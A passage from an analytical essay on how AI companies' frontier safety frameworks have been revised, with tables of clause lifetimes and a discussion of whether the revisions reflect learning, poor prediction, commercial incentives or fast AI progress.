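| Threshold | Anthropic: AI research, fourth wording | 2 Apr 2026 | 8 Jul 2026 | 97 | Relaxation | A constant pace should not count |
| Threshold | Anthropic: AI research, fifth wording | 8 Jul 2026 | 10 Nov 2026 | 125 | Reached | Expectations for future models |
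| Threshold | Anthropic: weapons help for novices | 15 Oct 2024 | 22 May 2025 | 219 | Reached | Could not rule out Claude Opus 4 |
| Threshold | Anthropic: novel weapons | 24 Feb 2026 | 26 May 2026 | 91 | Both | Closer match to the threat |
| Threshold | OpenAI: Low and Medium levels | 18 Dec 2023 | 15 Apr 2025 | 484 | Relaxation | No operational role |
| Threshold | OpenAI: High in biology, version 2 | 15 Apr 2025 | 17 Jul 2025 | 93 | Reached | Precaution with ChatGPT agent |
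| Threshold | Google DeepMind: AI research at 3x | 17 May 2024 | 4 Feb 2025 | 263 | Unclear | – |
| Threshold | Google DeepMind: AI research at 2x | 4 Feb 2025 | 22 Sep 2025 | 230 | Relaxation | – |
| Threshold | Meta: "uniquely enable" | 3 Feb 2025 | 7 Apr 2026 | 428 | Extension | – |
| Threshold | xAI: example test scores | 10 Feb 2025 | 20 Aug 2025 | 191 | Unclear | – |
| Threshold | xAI: limit on lying | 20 Aug 2025 | 30 Jun 2026 | 314 | Relaxation | – |
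| Testing | Anthropic: sixfold buffer | 19 Sep 2023 | 15 Oct 2024 | 392 | Relaxation | Science of testing not mature |
| Testing | Anthropic: three-month interval | 19 Sep 2023 | 15 Oct 2024 | 392 | Relaxation | Left less time for thorough tests |
| Testing | Anthropic: 1% allowance for extra work | 19 Sep 2023 | 15 Oct 2024 | 392 | Relaxation | Fixed methods go out of date |
| Testing | Anthropic: test at 4x effective compute | 19 Sep 2023 | 24 Feb 2026 | 889 | Unclear | Part of the wider rewrite |
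| Testing | OpenAI: test at 2x effective compute | 18 Dec 2023 | 15 Apr 2025 | 484 | Relaxation | – |
| Testing | Google DeepMind: test at 6x or three months | 17 May 2024 | 4 Feb 2025 | 263 | Relaxation | – |
| Commitment | Anthropic: safeguards whatever rivals do | 19 Sep 2023 | 24 Feb 2026 | 889 | Relaxation | Pausing alone might not reduce risk |
| Commitment | Anthropic: define next level's tests first | 19 Sep 2023 | 31 Mar 2025 | 559 | Relaxation | Needless complexity |
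| Commitment | Anthropic: protection from most insiders | 15 Oct 2024 | 14 May 2025 | 211 | Relaxation | More than the threats warranted |
| Commitment | Anthropic: full Risk Reports for all cleared staff | 24 Feb 2026 | 8 Jul 2026 | 134 | Relaxation | Too sensitive to share so widely |
| Commitment | OpenAI: monthly internal forecasts | 18 Dec 2023 | 15 Apr 2025 | 484 | Relaxation | – |
| Commitment | OpenAI: halt at Critical in cybersecurity | 15 Apr 2025 | 6 Aug 2026 | 478 | Reached | Could not rule out Astra |
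| Commitment | Google DeepMind: hold if safeguards are late | 17 May 2024 | 4 Feb 2025 | 263 | Relaxation | – |

OpenAI's halt clause is counted among the commitments because Astra exposed a gap in the planned response, while the description of the level worked. The clause's end date is the night before the announcement that Constantin (2026) covered in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*.

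| Kind | Clauses | Median days | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 5 | 484 | 263–497 |
| Thresholds | 15 | 219 | 37–484 |
| Testing methods | 6 | 392 | 263–889 |
| Commitments | 7 | 478 | 134–889 |

These medians are rough because the 33 clauses ended on only 17 dates, as a company usually changes several clauses at once. Six clauses lasted 484 days because OpenAI has replaced its framework only once. Three of those six are category clauses, so the category median is the lifetime of OpenAI's first version.

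Anthropic's repeated rewording also lowers the median time a threshold lasted. If its five AI research wordings count as one threshold, that threshold lasted 756 days before Anthropic reached it. Google DeepMind's two numbers for AI research lasted 493 days together. If each company's set counts as one threshold, the median threshold lasted 353 days instead of 219, which is still less than the median category.

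A clause can also stay in force after the tests behind it stop giving clear results, and the lifetimes in the table often include such periods. Anthropic's second AI research wording was in force for 330 days, but by the end the company was applying it mainly on the basis of a staff survey. The survey covered only 16 people, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

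### The clauses missing from the table

Changed clauses are easier to notice than unchanged ones. Companies list changes in changelogs, and critics write about promises that disappear, but hardly anyone writes about a sentence that has stayed the same for two years. This makes the frameworks look less stable than they are. Unannounced changes have the opposite effect, since readers find them only by comparing versions line by line.

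The table also overstates the share of changes that relax the rules. Of the 29 clauses that companies changed, 21 ended in a relaxation and only one in a plain extension. But companies often extend a framework by adding a new clause and leaving the old ones alone, as Google DeepMind did with its manipulation threshold, so most extensions don't appear in a table of how clauses ended.

The other bias comes from leaving out clauses that are still in force, because their final lifetimes aren't known yet. This removes many of the longest-lived clauses, and the effect is strongest for recent ones. All five clauses in the table that Anthropic wrote in 2026 lasted under 135 days, but a clause from that year is in the table only if it ended by December, which limits its lifetime to about nine months.

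For categories, adding the survivors changes the result completely. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still track at least nine categories between them:

- Anthropic tracks chemical and biological weapons (1,173 days on 5 December 2026) and AI research (781).
- OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons (1,083), cybersecurity (1,083) and self-improvement, which became a separate category in 2025 (599).
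- Google DeepMind tracks biological weapons, cyberattack and AI research (932 each) and manipulation (439).

The median lifetime of all 14 categories is at least 690 days, which is what it would be if the companies dropped the remaining nine tomorrow. The median for the dropped categories alone is 484 days.

Thresholds change much less. OpenAI's Critical levels for biology and self-improvement have both been in force for 599 days, and Google DeepMind's current wording for its first AI research threshold is 439 days old. Adding these three raises the median only from 219 to about 247 days. Other thresholds have survived too, especially at smaller developers, but no model has come close enough to test many of them.

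Some commitments have lasted well too. Anthropic's July 2026 policy keeps the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, which dates from 2023. It also keeps the October 2024 promises to have outsiders review compliance about once a year and to make no agreements that stop staff from raising safety concerns. These promises survived a complete rewrite of the policy, probably because Anthropic can keep them however capable its models become. Most of the commitments it withdrew were about safeguards or tests for future models.

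### Categories, thresholds and numbers

Categories outlast thresholds, but this is partly true by definition. A company that drops a category drops every threshold in it, but it can rewrite a threshold many times and keep the category. "Cybersecurity" is also broad enough to cover almost any hacking ability, so naming it as a risk is much easier than predicting the level at which hacking becomes dangerous. One exception is Google DeepMind's autonomy category, which lasted only 263 days.

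The categories that survive are mostly the ones that developers share. In METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks, eleven covered biological or chemical weapons, ten covered cyberattack, six covered AI research, and only two covered persuasion or manipulation. Nuclear weapons are an exception. Six frameworks included them, but OpenAI had already stopped giving them a threshold in its voluntary policy by the time of the comparison, and Anthropic later did the same.

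That developers agree is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems, because they read one another's frameworks. OpenAI wrote that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for choosing categories, and that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's. The companies also agree most on the parts that require the least prediction. METR found safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and provisions for updates in all twelve frameworks, but capability thresholds in only nine.

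The ten clauses in the table that consisted mainly of a figure, such as the sixfold buffer or xAI's limit on lying, had a median lifetime of 353 days. That is shorter than for categories but no shorter than for thresholds, even after repeated wordings are merged, so numbers did not expire fastest. Anthropic's rule about testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute lasted 889 days, as long as its promise to apply safeguards regardless of what its rivals did.

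In six of the ten cases, the company later replaced the figure with a general description or removed it. Companies have more often kept figures that set a baseline. OpenAI still compares biological risk with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic has reworded its AI research threshold twice since February 2026 but kept the doubling at its centre. Meta, by contrast, has added scores.

### The highest levels

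Companies usually describe a very dangerous model before they describe how they would handle one. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined in 2023, and Google DeepMind offered only further research for its upper level of deceptive alignment. OpenAI's instruction for Critical models in all three of its categories was to halt until it had specified the safeguards. For biology, it added only that it would contribute to public policy and pandemic preparedness.

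When companies specified safeguards in advance, they usually did so for the next level. Anthropic wrote its ASL-3 safeguards twenty months before it first used them, and much of its later plan for them held up. So companies could plan about one level ahead, at least for misuse.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are a partial exception. For models that automate research, Anthropic recommends controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from getting around its rules on internal use. This is quite specific, but Anthropic doesn't promise to do it on its own. Meta also gives a response for its Critical level, though only a general one.

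### Changes close to the moment of use

Several rules changed just before or after they would have constrained a company. Anthropic dropped its promise about tests for the next level 52 days before releasing Claude Opus 4, and narrowed its protection against insiders eight days before the release. It lengthened its testing interval after missing the old deadline by three days. Its July 2026 wording for AI research took effect a week before the date covered by its next Risk Report, in which Anthropic put the acceleration just under the threshold.

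Some revisions would fall near a release by chance. If a company releases an important model every 75 days and revises its framework on a random day, there is a 40% chance (30 / 75) that a release will follow within 30 days. The chance of a release within 30 days on either side is 80%. A revision near a release is therefore weak evidence that the release caused it. The evidence is stronger when the old wording would have imposed a specific requirement on that model, as the insider rule would have.

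There are also clear exceptions. OpenAI did not change its Critical cybersecurity clause until Astra arrived, and then followed much of it. xAI kept its limit on lying for about ten months after releasing a model that exceeded it. Persuasion is less clear. OpenAI's models were at Medium when it removed the category, and the next level would have blocked a release, but the gap between the two levels was very wide.

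In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. He also expects developers to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold when it is technically below it. He would prefer companies to honour thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count.

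The record partly fits the first prediction. xAI released a coding model that broke its limit and argued that the model wasn't dangerous. In its July revision, Anthropic excluded a situation it thought shouldn't count, but it had not reported any model over the old threshold. The second prediction is harder to check. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied safeguards before they had proof of danger, but Anthropic's rules already required this.

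### How competitors entered the promises

Between October 2024 and February 2026, the three leading developers made their safeguards depend more on what others did. Anthropic widened its exception for reckless competitors, Google DeepMind warned that its own adoption of safeguards might depend on others, and OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards. Anthropic then withdrew its unconditional promise. Its 2023 policy had already included a narrow exception of this kind for emergencies.

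The thresholds moved in the opposite direction. For at least some dangers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta all adopted baselines that exclude recent AI models, so a rival's release no longer makes their own look less dangerous. A company can now judge its model dangerous regardless of what rivals have released, but still cite those rivals when deciding how much protection to apply.

Companies have sometimes done more than these conditional promises required. OpenAI held back its largest training run in August 2026 and Anthropic delayed its next generation of models in November, both without waiting for competitors to do the same.

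### Persuasion and manipulation

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, and 160 days later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. This is the clearest case of two leading developers making opposite decisions about the same kind of danger within six months.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI disagreed less about the danger than this suggests. Google DeepMind expected the harm to develop fairly slowly and thought society could defend itself, which is close to OpenAI's view that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Both companies now call their work on the subject exploratory, as OpenAI does in its legal framework of May 2026.

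The companies differ mainly in what they think a framework is for. OpenAI includes a category only if the risk meets all five of its criteria, including that testers can measure it and that the harm is immediate or cannot be remedied. Google DeepMind was willing to set a provisional threshold while it worked out how to measure the danger. A list of categories reflects a company's rule for including dangers as well as its forecast of which ones will matter. OpenAI could therefore drop persuasion even if it still thought models might become dangerously persuasive.

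If they do, Google DeepMind would have a level to compare its model with, however imprecise, and a duty to respond once the model reached it, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would require nothing. If they don't, Google DeepMind will have spent time and money on tests it didn't need. That seems a fairly small loss, though OpenAI could reply that every extra category takes staff away from the weapons and cyberattack categories.

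## Does frequent revision show learning or poor prediction?

People who follow the frameworks closely explain the same revisions in four ways: the companies learned something, they predicted badly to begin with, they relaxed rules once those rules became burdensome, or AI changed too fast for anyone to predict better. One revision can fit several of these explanations, but they have different implications for how far to trust a company's next promise.

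### The case for learning

Anthropic and OpenAI have always expected to revise their frameworks. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* uses the same phrase. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, makes the fullest argument for expecting revision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he says he always thought of the 2023 policy as a first version.

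Karnofsky argues that a fixed rule helps only if the people who wrote it anticipated the future well. If they didn't, it can stop a company from doing the right thing later. Staff who find a rule unreasonable may also follow its letter and ignore its purpose. He worries that Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights led it to neglect less glamorous security work that would help against many kinds of attack. This would have been hard to learn without trying to follow the rule. GovAI thinks that today's frameworks won't remain adequate and that the industry shouldn't settle on one approach too early.

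### The case for poor prediction

A framework is supposed to help a company decide what to do when a new kind of model arrives. If the company has to rewrite it at that moment, the framework gave it little guidance.

Some support for this view comes from inside Anthropic. Zvi quotes Drake Thomas, an employee, who wrote that setting sensible, precise thresholds years in advance had proved extremely hard. Thomas considered this partly a success, because he thought it better to discover the problem in a voluntary policy than in a law. His colleague Sam Bowman said the company had misjudged what the political environment would be like by 2026. Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the policy, called it "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic should never have published it.

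After the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger said there was a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would force it to pause at some point, Habryka had also set up a prediction market on the question. By April 2026 the market probability was near zero. So at least one employee who publicly defended the policy seems to have been wrong about what it would do.

### The case for incentives

AI Lab Watch wrote in 2025 that OpenAI abandons its promises "whenever convenient". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, said in a post quoted by Zvi that AI companies promise to take expensive safety measures later and "renege as soon as the bill comes due". He could recall only one exception.

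Economists have a standard account of why such promises fail. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a government that doesn't want houses on a flood plain and announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. But once the houses exist, the government's best choice is to build the defences, so people who expect this build houses anyway. The announcement fails even though nobody is dishonest and nothing unexpected happens.

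A promise to pause has the same weakness. A company may sincerely want to make the promise in 2023, because it puts pressure on its staff and its competitors. When the time comes to pause, the company has already had those benefits and must now accept the drawbacks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that companies can't credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, no outside body could demand a justification or impose consequences.

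The main penalty for breaking a voluntary promise is embarrassment, and people disagree about how severe it should be. Karnofsky wants observers to judge each change on its merits, without presuming that change is bad. Zvi replies that people's anger at broken commitments was the enforcement mechanism. I think Zvi is right about how such promises work, since outsiders have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can withdraw without penalty. But Karnofsky is also right that harsh penalties can discourage ambitious policies. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy if he had known how people would treat revisions.

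Yudkowsky's generalisation looks weaker than it did in early 2026. OpenAI held back its largest training run in August, and Anthropic delayed its next generation of models in November. Zvi had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining may be too short to count, but it is closer to such a pause than he expected.

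### The case that AI moved too fast

When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were mostly chat programs. By the time of the rewrite, they could browse the web, run code and operate a computer. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, said the company was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities. He thought this showed how unprepared society was. He also worried that without clear thresholds, danger could rise slowly without any single moment that caused alarm.

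The strongest version of this argument is that evidence takes time to gather. Anthropic found that by the time a laboratory study of biological risk was finished, more powerful models were available. Even an excellent forecaster would then have to write rules using evidence about an older model.

### Rules that are meant to change

Other fields have rules that officials expect to revise. *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) uses the term "planned adaptation" for programmes that revise their rules as knowledge improves and also work to produce that knowledge.

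US limits on fine particles in the air are a useful example. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review them every five years with advice from an independent scientific committee, although the reviews often run late. The agency set the main annual limit at 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997, then lowered it to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. It published the evidence for each change, so few people would take the changes as proof that the 1997 limit was useless.

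The agency also can't consider the cost of compliance when it sets the limit, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001, but it can when deciding how and when to meet the limit. AI companies don't separate these questions this way. The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the company that would bear the cost, and Karnofsky described the pressure this put on Anthropic's assessments.

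Anthropic has some elements of planned adaptation, including regular reports, a public changelog and support for new research. It lacks an independent body that must examine the evidence before the company changes a threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest, but its main role in revisions is to advise the board.

### What outside graders found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

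These scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, but they still help to test the argument about pace. For analysing and evaluating risk, even the combined best practices scored only 39%, which may be because nobody yet has good methods. For governance, the combined score was 75% but the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, which banks and airlines have long used. Fast progress in AI can't explain why a company hasn't adopted an old practice that has little to do with what its models can do.

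Stelling and colleagues also found that revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind had lowered some of the companies' scores, often because vaguer wording replaced specific commitments. They suggest that current frameworks work better for learning inside a company than for holding it accountable. Flexible wording helps a company learn but makes it harder to hold the company accountable.

Zhu (2026, *Silent Revision*) compared the versions directly, tracing 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how firmly it bound the company, then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about the change and its direction.

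| Revision | Changed commitments that became weaker | Material changes the company didn't fully identify |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 82% | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 93% | 67% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 94% | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 74% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 38% | 48% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 46% | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 69% | 86% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 73% | 71% |
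| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | 71% | No account published |

"Weaker" here includes commitments that a company removed or moved to another document. Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) made them weaker. But companies also added 173 commitments. If every addition counts as a tightening, weakening changes make up 230 of 479, or about 48%. Companies weakened many of their original commitments, but these counts don't show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

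When companies published an account of their revisions, they fully identified only 36% of the material changes, mentioned another 34% in general terms, and left out the remaining 30%. For example, Zhu found that Anthropic's account of its first major revision didn't mention a change to its promise to pause. In 2023 the company had promised to pause whenever it couldn't meet its safety requirements, but from October 2024 it could first use temporary measures that gave the same protection.

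Companies failed to fully identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. This fits the incentives explanation, but almost all of the difference comes from changes they described vaguely, since they left out similar shares of each (33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings). They also failed to fully identify 62% of their additions, which they had every reason to advertise, so carelessness probably explains much of the incomplete disclosure.

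An important limitation of the study is that no second person coded the changes independently. Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu settled the disputed cases himself. Claude's developer, Anthropic, is also one of the companies in the comparison. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and its direction, which would make it much easier to tell why the frameworks change. This proposal doesn't depend on the study's exact percentages.

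### Telling the explanations apart

One test is whether a company changed a rule just before it would have applied. Anthropic narrowed its protection against insiders eight days before releasing the first model that needed it, which suggests that incentives drove the change. OpenAI kept its halt clause for Critical models when Astra reached that level, which counts in its favour. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite is harder to classify. No model had crossed the next thresholds, but Karnofsky thought the last possible moment for a change might come fairly soon.

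A company that has learned something should be able to cite new evidence. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it described its laboratory trial and its experience with the ASL-3 safeguards. When Google DeepMind removed the number from its AI research threshold, it said only that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve months. It cited regulatory obligations for the change, so a legal minimum seems to have led it to promise less.

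Whether keeping the old text would have hurt the company commercially also matters. OpenAI gained little commercially by dropping its Low and Medium levels, since it could release models at either level. Keeping Anthropic's promise to pause could have been very expensive. Keeping its old insider rule might have been too, because Karnofsky thought it was unrealistic to stop sophisticated employees with authorised access in the time available. He was describing one of two ways that staff understood the ASL-3 standard, so his account doesn't settle whether Anthropic met the old footnote. Dropping an expensive rule also doesn't prove bad faith, since any rule that changes what a company does will probably cost it some money.

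If companies are getting better at writing rules, the new text should last longer than the old. OpenAI's second framework has outlasted its first, though the company has publicly called it insufficient since August. Google DeepMind replaced its second version sooner than its first, and its third sooner still. Anthropic reworded its AI research threshold twice within five months in 2026, after keeping the previous wording for most of a year. How long text lasts is the least reliable of the tests, because an equally good rule will become outdated sooner when models improve faster.

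The remaining test is whether companies publicly score their earlier predictions. Anthropic does this best. In 2024 it disclosed its shortfalls, in 2026 it assessed which of its original hopes had failed, and it now grades its Roadmap goals. Google DeepMind reported meeting its deadline for implementing its first framework. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any of the internal forecasts it promised.

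Anthropic's rewrite passes the tests of evidence and public scoring, but it removed a very burdensome obligation. I don't think these findings conflict. Much of what Anthropic learned from experience was how hard its promise would be to keep and how little a pause might persuade others. It didn't learn that the dangers were smaller than it had thought. That kind of learning can justify a revision, but it should make outsiders more cautious about the next promise that would be hard to keep.

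### How far ahead anyone could have seen

In March 2025 METR estimated that the length of software tasks AI models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in the most recent year. Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards twenty months after describing them. In twenty months, task length would grow about sevenfold if it doubled every seven months (2^(20/7) ≈ 7.2), and 32-fold if it doubled every four. METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which suggests that the factor may now be larger still.

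No one can reasonably be expected to write precise tests for a model twenty months ahead. Even counting repeated wordings as one threshold, the median threshold that ended had lasted less than a year. A company that waits for a precise threshold before building safeguards of this kind will often be late.

Some safeguards take much less time. OpenAI restarted its largest training run, with new safeguards, 22 days after it concluded that Astra might be Critical, partly because it was willing to hold the run back. Karnofsky thought that protection against the most capable state hackers, by contrast, might require a pause of several years. So a company can write some of its monitoring rules fairly late, but has to start on its strongest security long before it knows which model will need it.

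People foresaw some of the problems that later forced revisions. Karnofsky, who helped design the idea behind these policies, says that when he first promoted them, he already thought security against state attackers looked unachievable if powerful AI arrived very soon. He supported including such goals anyway because he wanted companies to agree they were desirable and expected them to "figure something out" later. Anthropic's trouble with its promise of such security was therefore not simply a failure of prediction.

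OpenAI also had a warning in May 2025, when Zvi wrote that it needed to prepare its safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level. He could see this without knowing when such a model would arrive or what it could do. OpenAI then had about fifteen months to prepare before Astra.
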